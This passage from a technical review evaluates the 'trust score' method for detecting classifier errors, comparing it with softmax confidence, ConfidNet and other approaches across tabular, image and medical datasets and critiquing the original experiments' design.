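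Training a network to form tighter clusters has had mixed results. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that penalising distance from the class centre made out-of-distribution inputs harder to detect. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's distance term instead raised the AUROC for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar from 0.80 to 0.87. Their term also pushes different classes apart, which may explain the difference.

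### Features from another model

Distances can be measured in the feature space of a second model, so that the classifier's mistakes don't affect them. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026), for example, looks for suspicious labels by comparing each image with its ten nearest neighbours in the feature space of a ResNet-50 that was trained on ImageNet and never adapted to the task.

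Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, measuring distances in either a network's own features or its partner's. When ordinary networks used their own features, the distance score had an error AUROC of 0.775. This rose to 0.876 when the features came from a second network trained with the added distance term. But when both networks had been trained with that term, using the partner's features only raised the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.872. Most of the first gain therefore seems to have come from better features, and little from their independence. However, two networks with the same design and training data may not be very independent.

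Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, used models that differ more. They checked predictions by CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". For each class, they averaged the features of 16 labelled images. They then added the new image's similarity to the average for its predicted class to CLIP's softmax confidence. These are the average results on ten datasets:

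| Score | Error AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.822 |
| Softmax confidence plus similarity in CLIP's own image features | 0.847 |
| Softmax confidence plus similarity in MoCo v2 features | 0.844 |
| Softmax confidence plus similarity in DINOv2 features | 0.870 |
| Similarity in DINOv2 features alone | 0.772 |

CLIP's own image features help because the labelled images add information that the text comparison did not use. Replacing them with features from DINOv2, a separately trained image model, improves the results further by about the same amount. MoCo v2 is also separate from CLIP but does no better than CLIP's own features, so using a separate model isn't enough if its features are weaker. The best choice varied with the task. DINOv2 raised the error AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 on flowers, but CLIP's own features did better on car models.

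This method ignores the distance to other classes, so it is not a trust score. But DINOv2 similarity alone did worse than softmax confidence alone, which suggests that an independent feature space works best when used together with confidence.

Features from another model can also reflect irrelevant details, such as an image's background. Dong and colleagues tested their method on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The method's advantage over softmax confidence narrowed when the labelled images came from the biased training set.

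A specialised model is not always better than a general one. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) scored generated microscope images by their distance from real ones. The scores' correlation with a separate measure of image quality was 0.05 with features from OpenPhenom, a model built for such images, and 0.80 with features from the general-purpose model SigLIP. The paper attributes the low correlation to the very small spread of OpenPhenom's features within each class. The paper's distance measure divides by that spread, which can magnify noise, so the ordinary distances in a trust score might be less affected.

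## What the original experiments found

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on small tabular datasets and on images. It beat the classifiers' own confidence on every tabular dataset but gave little or no improvement on the images. They published the results as plots without tables of numbers, so readers can see which score did better but not exactly by how much.

### How to read the curves

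Each plot shows precision against percentile. In the plots for finding trustworthy predictions, percentile 80 refers to the 20% of test predictions with the highest scores, and precision is the share of them that are correct. The plots for finding suspicious predictions reverse the sign of the score, so percentile 80 refers to the 20% with the lowest scores, and precision is the share of them that are wrong.

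Take the ten predictions used earlier to explain error AUROC, of which seven are correct. Softmax confidence ranked one of the errors third from the top, at 0.97. Suppose a trust score ranks that error last and otherwise keeps the same order. The curves would then pass through these points:

| Percentile | Predictions counted | Correct among the highest, softmax confidence | Correct among the highest, trust score | Wrong among the lowest, softmax confidence | Wrong among the lowest, trust score |
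|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 30 | 7 | 71% | 86% | 29% | 43% |
| 50 | 5 | 80% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 70 | 3 | 67% | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 80 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The classifier's error rate is 30%, so with a perfect score the trustworthy curve would reach 100% at percentile 30 and the suspicious curve at percentile 70. A dotted vertical line in each plot marks this ideal.

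The softmax curve for trustworthy predictions falls from 80% to 67% between percentiles 50 and 70, because the confident error makes up a larger share of the group as the group shrinks. Jiang and colleagues were surprised that many of their baseline curves did not rise steadily, while the trust score's precision generally rose.

One reviewer of the paper by Jiang and colleagues asked whether the two kinds of plot are the inverse of each other. They nearly are, because anyone who knows the overall accuracy and the number of errors among the top 80% of predictions can work out how many errors are in the bottom 20%. But for an accurate classifier, the plots of suspicious predictions are much more informative. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors in 10,000 predictions, and one score places 80 of them in the lowest 1% while another places only 40 there. The plots of suspicious predictions then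 show 80% and 40%, while the accuracy of the remaining predictions is 99.8% and 99.4%.

### The two baselines

The main baseline is the model's own confidence. The other is a nearest-neighbour ratio, which compares the input's distances to its closest and second-closest classes and ignores the predicted label. In the worked example, the input at (5.5,5.5) lies deep among the B points. Its ratio, written so that higher is better, is 9 whatever the classifier predicts. Its trust score is 9 if the classifier predicts B and 0.11 if it predicts A.

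This is a useful control because both scores use the same training points and distances, so any improvement from the trust score must come from checking the predicted label. The ratio can find inputs that lie between two classes, but not a confident mistake in the middle of the wrong class.

Jiang and colleagues left out calibration methods because these typically don't change the order of the scores, at least with two classes. The omission matters little on CIFAR-100, where the trust score gave no clear improvement even over uncalibrated confidence. It matters more on tasks with several classes where the trust score beat confidence, such as Digits (small images of handwritten digits), because calibrating the confidence scores with a suitable temperature might have narrowed the gap.

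### Small tables of data

For tabular data, Jiang and colleagues used five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use to compare learning methods. They tested the trust score on each dataset with three kinds of classifier: a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. In each run, they split the data at random into two halves with the same mix of classes, fitted the score on one half and tested it on the other. They plotted averages over repeated runs, with 20 runs for the examples in the main text.

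The trust score had higher precision than the competing confidence scores throughout, for both trustworthy and suspicious predictions. This held for three very different classifiers, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a quirk of neural networks. But it is less clear how strong the competing scores were.

The evaluation script that Google (2018) released fits every classifier with fixed settings. The random forest uses scikit-learn's defaults, which in 2018 meant ten trees. Each tree usually gives its whole vote to one class, so the forest's confidence is nearly always a multiple of 0.1 and many predictions tie. If all ten trees agree on 40% of the predictions, confidence can't rank those predictions. The script includes every tied prediction, so in that case the confidence curve stays flat above percentile 60, while the trust score can still pick out the best cases.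 A forest of 100 trees, which later became the library's default, would have been a stronger baseline and needed very little extra computation.

The script's neural network may also produce poor confidence scores. By default, it trains for 10,000 steps on batches of 100 examples, with no check for overfitting. On half of the Iris dataset (75 flowers), that is more than 13,000 passes through the training data. A network trained for that long is likely to give nearly every prediction a confidence close to 100%. The published runs may have used other settings, and the Digits runs did use smaller batches, but the script gives some reason to suspect that the trust score was compared with poor confidence scores.

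Seldon repeated the comparison on Iris with a logistic regression and ten random half splits, and found that the trust score typically gave higher precision. This test is very small, since the top 20% of 75 test flowers is only 15 flowers, and a single error changes the precision by almost seven percentage points. Averaging over many splits smooths the curve, but every split draws on the same 150 flowers. Similarly, the error bands in the original plots show how much the result depends on the split, but reveal little about how it would vary with newly collected data.

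### Training the classifier for longer

Jiang and colleagues also trained a neural network on Digits for different lengths of time, with 20 runs for each. The trust score outperformed the network's confidence throughout, but its advantage shrank as the network became more accurate. They concluded that the score adds less information to a better model.

Some of the shrinkage may come from the way they measured it. Suppose that, among 1,000 predictions, the lowest tenth by trust score always contains 60% of the errors and the lowest tenth by confidence always contains 40%:

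| Errors in 1,000 predictions | Precision, trust score | Precision, confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 10 | 6% | 4% | 2 points |

Both scores find the same share of errors as before, but the gap between the curves is ten times smaller. Error AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it would have helped distinguish a real loss of information from this effect.

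### Four image datasets

For the image tests, Jiang and colleagues used networks that were already trained. They used VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, for the two CIFAR datasets and smaller convolutional networks for MNIST and SVHN. The table gives the accuracies they report and the number of errors these imply.

| Dataset | Classes | Test images | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
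| MNIST | 10 | 10,000 | 99.07% | 93 |
| SVHN | 10 | 26,032 | 95.45% | about 1,184 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,000 | 93.56% | 644 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 70.48% | 2,952 |

The experiments measured distances in three feature spaces taken from the classifier: the logits, the fully connected layer before them, and that layer reduced to 20 dimensions with PCA. The fully connected layer had 128 dimensions in the MNIST network and 512 in the others.

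The trust score gave little or no improvement over softmax confidence, and the choice of layer made little difference. The curves for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 are in the main text, and those for CIFAR-100, which Jiang and colleagues call "essentially a negative result", are in the appendix.

Accuracy alone can't explain this pattern. On Digits, the trust score helped most when the network was poor, but on CIFAR-100, where the network got almost three in ten images wrong, the score did not detect errors better than confidence did. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with only 500 training images in each, so the nearest other class may often have been closer than the right class even when the network was correct.

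Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak results to high-dimensional data. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) suggests the same explanation for its own results, in which the trust score beat the baseline on MNIST but did worse on more complex images. However, high dimensionality can't be the only cause. The logits of a ten-class network have only ten dimensions and the PCA features have 20, while an image in Digits has 64 pixels. The trust score still worked well with the 64 pixels and poorly with the ten logits.

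The image tests differed from the tests on tables in two other ways. The networks were stronger on three of the four datasets than a barely trained network on Digits, and the distances were measured between features inside the classifier instead of between raw inputs. Neighbours found with a network's own features tend to repeat its mistakes, so using those features may have removed much of what made the score useful on tables. Jiang and colleagues did not test the same networks with features from an unrelated model, which would have separated the effect of the images from the effect of the features.

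### The first version was more optimistic

The first version of the paper, from May 2018, had different image experiments from the final version and drew broader conclusions. It used Inception-v3, a large image classifier, on 20 classes sampled from ImageNet, with 10,000 images to fit the trust score and 4,000 to test it. The trust score did better than the baselines, and layers closer to the output generally gave better results than earlier ones. The final version used four other datasets and found little difference between layers.

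Using only 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes probably made the task easier for a neighbour method, because most of the easily confused classes would be missing. ImageNet has about 120 breeds of dog, but a random sample of 20 classes would contain only two or three of them.

The first version also varied the batch size and learning rate of a network trained on MNIST. As accuracy rose, suspicious predictions became harder to find, but trustworthy ones became no easier to find. The trust score beat the baselines throughout.

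That version also included five baselines that the final version omits. One was the distance to the closest class divided by the sum of the distances to all the others. The other four were neural networks trained to predict the classifier's mistakes or its correctness from the input features, the classifier's confidence, or both. On the ImageNet task, these networks did so badly that their curves fell outside the plot. A learned error detector can be a strong competitor when trained well, so the poor result may be due more to these particular networks than to the approach.

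The paper's conclusion also became more cautious. The first version concludes that the trust score consistently outperforms confidence and many baselines across many datasets. The final version limits this claim to "low to mid dimensional datasets". The abstract listed online still overstates the results. It claims that the score consistently beats confidence "as well as many other baselines", but the final experiments include only one baseline besides confidence.

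The NeurIPS reviewers apparently judged the earlier experiments. One praised the comparison of deeper and shallower layers, another found the evaluation persuasive because the trust score performed best in every graph, and a third considered the experiments sufficient. We can therefore learn little from their approval about the later image results, which were much less favourable.

### Weaknesses in the design

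A reviewer of the paper by Jiang and colleagues objected that the percentiles seemed to come from the test set. Google's script does compute them that way. This is reasonable for comparing two rankings, because it makes both scores select the same number of predictions, apart from ties, and doesn't use the test labels to choose them. But the experiments don't show how well a threshold fixed in advance would work, which a hospital would need to know. The reviewer suggested taking percentiles from the training set instead, but trust scores computed on training data are not useful for setting a threshold.

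The same reviewer pointed out that predictions with scores in the 90th percentile are not necessarily right 90% of the time, and cautioned against calling the score "trust".

Another reviewer asked whether the classifiers were as good as the best available for these tasks, and suggested that, with two classes, a score better than confidence should make the classifier itself more accurate. This holds whenever more than half the flagged predictions are wrong. A suspicious curve well above 50% on a two-class task is therefore partly a sign of a weak classifier. Training a better classifier may be more sensible than adding a score to detect its mistakes.

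The tuning also slightly favoured the trust score. Jiang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for the percentile marked by the dotted line in the plots for detecting suspicious predictions, but did not similarly tune the confidence baseline.

The experiments compared the trust score with few other methods. The paper cites deep ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off, and Papernot and McDaniel's neighbour method, but it doesn't compare the trust score with any of them. Ensembles and dropout require more computation or access to the network, so they would not suit every user of a trust score, but a comparison would have shown what those users give up by not using them.

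The range of data was also narrow. The original paper used five UCI datasets, while Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, later compared error detectors on 125. Five datasets can show that a method is promising, but they are too few to show how often it will fail on other tabular data.

Later work also set stricter standards for reporting. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) used the same four image datasets, and its main measure was AUPR-Error, which gives one number per method. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends a single standard measure that works for any confidence score, and tests that cover many causes of failure, including corrupted images and new classes. The 2018 tests on tabular data drew training and test examples at random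 from the same dataset, and the image tests used the standard test sets. They therefore measured how well the score finds errors on data like the training data, although Jiang and colleagues also suggested using it to detect distribution shift.

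## Independent comparisons with softmax confidence and other alternatives

In the 2018 experiments, the trust score performed strongly on small tables of data but weakly on images. Other researchers have mostly tested it on images, where softmax confidence has usually done better. There is less independent evidence on tables and text, and it doesn't clearly confirm the original result.

### ConfidNet

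In 2019, *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* quantified the trust score's performance on images, comparing it with softmax confidence and a new method called ConfidNet. It used the same four datasets and kinds of network as Jiang and colleagues, and added a very small network for MNIST.

Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. It predicts cat with a softmax confidence of 0.6, whatever the photograph shows. If the animal is a dog, the probability of the true class is only 0.3. When the true class probability is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. With $K$ classes, the prediction must be wrong if the true class probability is below $1/K$, because the largest of $K$ probabilities is at least $1/K$. Between these two values the prediction can be right or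 wrong, although the paper found very little overlap between the true class probabilities of right and wrong predictions in practice.

The true class probability would make an excellent score, but nobody can compute it without the label. ConfidNet is a second network that tries to predict it from the classifier's penultimate layer. It has five layers and outputs a number $c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared error

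$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(c(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the classifier's probability for the true class of training image $i$. The classifier itself stays fixed, so its predictions don't change. A second stage of training also adjusts a copy of the classifier's earlier layers, which only ConfidNet uses.

If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, the best prediction under squared error would be the sum of their squares (0.46 in the example), which can be computed from the softmax output without a second network. ConfidNet can therefore improve on such simple formulas only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong and the errors can be predicted from the features.

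ConfidNet also needs errors to learn from. When the classifier gets a training image right, the true class probability is the same as the softmax confidence, so ConfidNet can learn something different only from the training errors. The researchers tried training it on a held-out tenth of the data, but with an accurate classifier such a small set contained no more errors than the training set. Training on the held-out data lowered AUPR-Error for the smallest network from 57% to 33%, below the 38% that softmax confidence achieved. The trust score needs labelled examples too, but it doesn't need errors.

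The table gives AUPR-Error in percent for the full comparison:

| Dataset and network | Softmax confidence | Trust score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 37.70 | 52.18 | 57.37 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.05 | 35.88 | 45.89 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 48.18 | 43.32 | 50.72 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.36 | 38.10 | 49.94 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.99 | 66.82 | 73.68 |
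| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53 | 20.42 | 50.51 |

The trust score clearly beat softmax confidence only with the smallest network. On SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets it was 5 to 7 points behind, worse than the "little or no improvement" that the 2018 curves suggested. The CIFAR-100 figures are high for every method because the network gets about a third of the images wrong, so even a random order would score about a third. The researchers ran Google's trust score code, so the results are presumably for the version that uses the second-nearest point of each class.

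The MNIST differences involve only a few images. The convolutional network made 90 errors on 10,000 test images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions, softmax confidence accepted 5 of the 90 errors, the trust score accepted 9, and ConfidNet accepted 3. The trust score was slightly ahead of softmax confidence on AUPR-Error but behind it on this measure.

In CamVid, a dataset of street scenes, the network has to classify every pixel, so every training pixel is a possible neighbour. Searching them all would have taken too long, so the researchers computed trust scores from a small random sample of pixels in each training and test image. Sampling the test pixels shouldn't matter much, because it leaves the error rate about the same. Sampling the training pixels may well have hurt the score, since a class that covers little of the image, such as road signs, could have lost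 most of its examples. The result shows how impractical the trust score is for this task, but it does not fairly measure how well the score would rank predictions with all the training data.

The same group later repeated the classification tests five times. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, report these averages, with the spread between runs:

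| Dataset and network | Softmax confidence | Trust score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 47.3 ± 1.7 | 52.1 ± 1.8 | 59.7 ± 1.9 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 36.1 ± 3.6 | 33.5 ± 3.8 | 45.5 ± 3.8 |
| SVHN | 46.2 ± 0.5 | 44.8 ± 1.3 | 48.6 ± 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.4 ± 0.7 | 41.8 ± 2.0 | 53.7 ± 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 73.6 ± 0.6 |

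With the smallest network, the trust score's lead over softmax confidence shrank from 14.5 points to 4.9, because softmax confidence gained almost ten points while the trust score hardly changed. That gain is nearly six times the spread between runs, so the setup had probably changed as well. With the convolutional network on MNIST, the trust score went from slightly ahead to slightly behind. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all coverage levels, was 1.3% with softmax confidence and 1.8% with the trust score.

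ConfidNet's inventors ran both tests. People usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which is a reason for caution about ConfidNet's results. This matters less for the comparison between softmax confidence and the trust score, because neither method was theirs.

A test by another group was indeed less kind to ConfidNet. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compared it with softmax confidence on six datasets. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, again as an average error rate among accepted predictions, for test images like the training images:

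| Dataset | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 6.2% | 14.3% |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes) | 0.82% | 0.83% |
| CAMELYON (tissue samples) | 1.01% | 0.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 0.53% |
| SVHN | 0.49% | 0.48% |

ConfidNet did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which its inventors had also used to test it, and much worse on the wildlife photographs. Its best result, on CAMELYON, is also the least certain, because scores on that dataset varied so much that the researchers doubled the number of runs. The study did not include the trust score.

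### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues did test the trust score, and they had no method of their own to promote. They compared nine scores on six collections of medical images. Three of the scores were softmax confidence, the trust score and ConfidNet. The others were:

- DOCTOR, which uses the sum of the squared softmax probabilities
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a Laplace approximation and SWAG, two ways of allowing for uncertainty in a network's weights
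- DUQ, which trains a special network and measures the distance to each class's centroid
- ensembles of three networks

Bernhardt and colleagues trained each network five times from different random starts. They used dropout when training every network, including the one that supplied the softmax confidence. Some earlier studies had trained the softmax baseline without dropout, which makes it impossible to tell whether a better result came from the score or from the training. They measured trust scores in the penultimate layer.

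None of the other eight scores consistently beat softmax confidence. Ensembles classified more images correctly, but they were not consistently better at ranking their own predictions. The researchers repeated the test with two more network designs, leaving out SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ because of the computation they required, and again found no score that consistently beat softmax confidence.

Softmax confidence was hard to beat, but it may still not be good enough for clinical use. Although its error AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, at a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct predictions it also accepted a large share of the errors on most datasets.

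The trust score's results varied more from one dataset to another. Bernhardt and colleagues show them only as plots, so the last column is in words:

| Dataset | Task | Classifier | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 11 organs on CT slices | 90% accuracy | Good |
| PathMNIST | 9 classes of colon tissue | 84% accuracy | Good |
| TissueMNIST | 8 types of kidney cell | 66% accuracy | Clearly worse |
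| BUSI | Normal, benign or malignant breast ultrasound | 74% accuracy | Good |
| RSNA Pneumonia | Signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays | AUROC 0.87 | Clearly worse |
| EyePACS | Sight-threatening eye disease | AUROC 0.90 | Good |

The PathMNIST result is encouraging because the test images came from a different clinic than the training images. The BUSI result is weak evidence, since its test set has only 156 images and the network misclassified about 40 of them.

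To find out why the trust score did badly on TissueMNIST and RSNA Pneumonia, Bernhardt and colleagues mapped each network's feature space with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay together. The classes were less clearly separated on these two datasets. This is consistent with the poor results, because when classes overlap, chance largely determines which example of each class is nearest.

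But the maps show only that overlap and poor trust scores occurred together. Two particular datasets out of six would be the least separated by chance one time in fifteen, and the researchers looked for an explanation after they had seen the results. They also judged the separation by eye, on maps that don't preserve the distances used to compute trust scores. TissueMNIST also had the least accurate network, and whatever makes its kidney cells hard to tell apart could have caused both the overlap and the poor trust scores.

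A better test would change the separation while keeping the images the same. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's experiments with an added distance term came close to this. Their results support the explanation, although the experiments used a different score and the added term also changed the classifier.

The benchmark also didn't test the trust score with features from an unrelated model, which might have repeated fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

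### Tables and text

The original claim was strongest for small tables of data, so independent tests there would be especially valuable. *MACEst* introduces a confidence estimate based on neighbours and evaluates it on seven datasets, including brain-wave readings, census records and two collections of text, but that evaluation leaves out the trust score. It measures how close each method's probabilities are to what actually happened, and a trust score isn't a probability.

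The paper trained a random forest on handwritten digits that was right about 95% of the time. It calibrated the forest's confidence in four ways and compared each result with trust scores computed from the first 50 principal components of the images. On ordinary test digits, the rank correlation between trust score and confidence was between 0.77 and 0.81. On 10,000 images of random noise, it dropped to between 0.06 and 0.11. About 30% of the noise images had a confidence above 0.8, while 95% had a trust score of 1.05 or less.

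The two scores behave differently on noise, but this doesn't show which is better at finding errors. Noise has no right label, so there are no correct predictions to rank above the wrong ones. On the real digits, about 19 in 20 predictions were correct, so the correlation mostly reflects how the two scores order correct predictions. They could agree on nearly all of those and still rank the errors very differently.

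The seven datasets do offer an indirect hint about where neighbours are useful. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better:

| Data | MACEst | Calibrated confidence of a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-wave readings | 0.042 | 0.065 to 0.068 |
| Census records | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Sentiment of short texts | 0.162 | 0.156 to 0.167 |
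| Newsgroup posts | 0.109 | 0.079 to 0.083 |

The neighbour method did better on the brain-wave readings, equally well on the census records and the sentiment task, and worse on the newsgroup posts. The paper attributes the newsgroup result to the method's simple measure of similarity between texts, which started from word counts. A trust score for text would have the same problem, so its user would need to find a feature space in which texts with the same label lie close together.

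The direct evidence comes from tests under distribution shift, by Lahoti and colleagues on tabular data and by Chen and colleagues on product reviews. In both, the trust score had no consistent advantage over the classifier's own confidence or uncertainty measure. These results show that the trust score's advantage on tabular data isn't universal, but they don't contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, who tested on unshifted data.

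Seldon repeated the test on unshifted Iris data and got a result that agreed with the original, but its test was very small. A convincing test would need many tabular datasets, well-tuned classifiers and a standard measure such as error AUROC. Qiu and Miikkulainen's large comparison of error detectors shows that such a test is feasible.

### ImageNet

In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, a paper about ImageNet, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) include the trust score in their results tables and criticise it for scaling poorly, but they did not run it on ImageNet. Their ImageNet experiments train a second network to predict whether the classifier is right, and compare four loss functions. When both networks were ViT-B/16 transformers, the error AUROC was 0.52 with each of two standard losses, 0.60 with ConfidNet's loss and 0.74 with the new "steep slope" loss.

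The comparison doesn't include plain softmax confidence either, which makes 0.74 look better than it is. Shin and Kim measured 0.86 for softmax confidence with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet photographs with simulated bad weather. The two transformers may have been trained differently, but softmax confidence would probably have beaten all four learned detectors.

The ImageNet figures for AUPR-Error also look unreliable. The steep slope loss has the highest AUROC, but its AUPR-Error is only 10.3%. A random ranking would score about 16.1%, the share of predictions that are wrong. Among the other losses too, a better AUROC goes with a worse AUPR-Error. The calculation may have ranked the predictions in the wrong direction.

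The trust score does appear in the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its figures match those in the 2019 ConfidNet paper to the second decimal place. Luo and colleagues evidently copied them, so the figures don't count as a second test.

Shin and Kim ran the trust score on ImageNet, where it roughly matched softmax confidence for one network and did worse for two others. These results are similar to those on smaller images and don't suggest that ImageNet's thousand classes make the trust score useless.

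### How strong a baseline softmax confidence is now

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compared softmax confidence with methods from four research fields, on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes, and new classes. None of these methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range. Methods designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs did best on images from completely different datasets, such as house numbers shown to a network trained to recognise objects, but they did worse than softmax confidence on less drastic shifts.

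The same study found that a rounding error had made softmax confidence look weaker than it is in many comparisons. Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1. With two classes, the confidence therefore rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17, and all such predictions tie. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the predictions. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the error AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax also helps, because it shrinks the gaps.

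For the convolutional networks in the study, 32-bit rounding made little difference, so it probably doesn't explain the trust score's results on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. It could have affected the 2018 tests on small tabular datasets if those networks really trained for thousands of passes, since long training tends to produce very large gaps. In that case, part of the trust score's advantage would have come from ties that a different number format could have broken.

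Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They mixed unfamiliar images into the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet test sets and counted every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, none of eighteen other scores had a higher F1 score than softmax confidence on either dataset. When the images were very different, the best alternative beat softmax confidence by one percentage point or less.

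One of the eighteen was a plain nearest-neighbour distance, which measures how far an image is from the training data without checking the predicted class. The table gives the average error rate among accepted predictions:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Neighbour distance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 20.3% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 36.8% | 34.7% | 33.5% |
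| ImageNet | Similar | 24.1% | 26.1% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet | Very different | 9.8% | 10.3% | 7.9% |

The distance alone beat softmax confidence in only one row, but using both reduced the error rate in every row. Some of that improvement is guaranteed, because the measure uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. To check this, Li and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance for softmax confidence and ReAct, a score not based on neighbours. The F1 score was 0.244 for softmax confidence, 0.249 for ReAct and 0.260 for the two together, so a small gain remained.

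A trust score may not help in the same way because, unlike plain distance, it doesn't separate unfamiliar images from borderline ones.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested another popular idea. They changed each image slightly in six ways, for example by rotating it two degrees or blurring it, and checked whether the prediction and its confidence stayed the same. Over 201 evaluations, the resulting consistency score was worse on average than softmax confidence at finding errors on clean images, for every family of networks:

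| Networks | Error AUROC, softmax confidence | Error AUROC, consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with a new last layer | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers with a new last layer | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Thirteen mixed networks on CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.778 |

The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Temperature scaling left the average at 0.876 for the networks in the first row.

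There were exceptions. When an attacker had altered images to mislead the network, the consistency score separated them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for softmax confidence. A value below 0.5 means the network tended to be more confident about the altered images than the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score was also better at finding errors than the gap between the two largest logits was. Even on clean images, averaging the network's confidence over several slightly shifted or mirrored copies of an image found errors better than its confidence on the original alone, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920, though that average is still a form of softmax confidence.

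Of these recent studies, only Shin and Kim's tested the trust score. The evidence against it on images therefore comes mainly from the two ConfidNet papers, the medical benchmark and Shin and Kim's results. The broader benchmarks show how well a confidence score must perform to be competitive, but they don't measure how far the trust score falls short.

Kalita and Singh also prove a result that helps to explain when any extra score can be useful. Let $z$ be the logits for an input and $s$ the extra score. If $s$ has no connection with correctness among inputs that share the same logits, then

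$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, s) = P(\text{correct} \mid z)$$

and no combination of $z$ and $s$ can have a higher error AUROC than the best score based on $z$ alone. They prove this for consistency scores, but the argument doesn't depend on how one computes $s$.

A trust score based on distances between logits always meets this condition. Once the training data are fixed, the logits determine the predicted class and all the distances, so the score can't contain information that the logits lack. It can still beat softmax confidence, which is only one way to turn logits into a score and not necessarily the best. A trust score based on distances between raw inputs, or in another model's feature space, can contain new information, which may partly explain the better results on tabular data in 2018.

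The result also suggests a more informative test than another overall comparison, which is to check whether the extra score still separates right from wrong among predictions with nearly the same softmax confidence. Kalita and Singh did something similar with predictions whose confidence was at least 0.90, about 600 images per run with 15 errors. Checking whether the predicted label survived the six changes was almost no better than chance at detecting these errors, with an AUROC of 0.508, while the gap between the two largest logits reached 0.773. The same test would suit the trust score well, since it was designed to catch confident errors.

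## Later methods that change the neighbour comparison

Later researchers have changed how much each neighbour counts, what makes two examples near each other, and whether the comparison needs training examples. Most of their scores also use something the trust score doesn't, such as the classifier's confidence or extra labelled data, so a better result may not come from a better comparison of neighbours. Of the researchers below, only Xiong and colleagues compared how well their method and the trust score find errors.

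### Learning how much each neighbour counts

Their method, NeighborAgg, finds the $K$ nearest training examples in each class and converts each distance $d$ into a similarity $e^{-d}$. This is 1 for an exact match and close to 0 for a distant example. With $C$ classes, the result is a list $h$ of $C \times K$ similarities. A second list, $p$, holds the classifier's probability for each class. NeighborAgg combines the two lists as

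$$t = \text{softmax}\bigl(W^{\top}\sigma([\,W_h h,\; W_p\, p\,])\bigr)$$

The weights in $W_h$ and $W_p$ reduce each list to $C$ numbers, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W$ combines the results. The output $t$ contains a probability for every class, and the score is the probability of the class the classifier predicted. Training on labelled validation data adjusts the weights so that the true class has a high probability in $t$. NeighborAgg is therefore a second classifier that takes the first one's output as part of its input.

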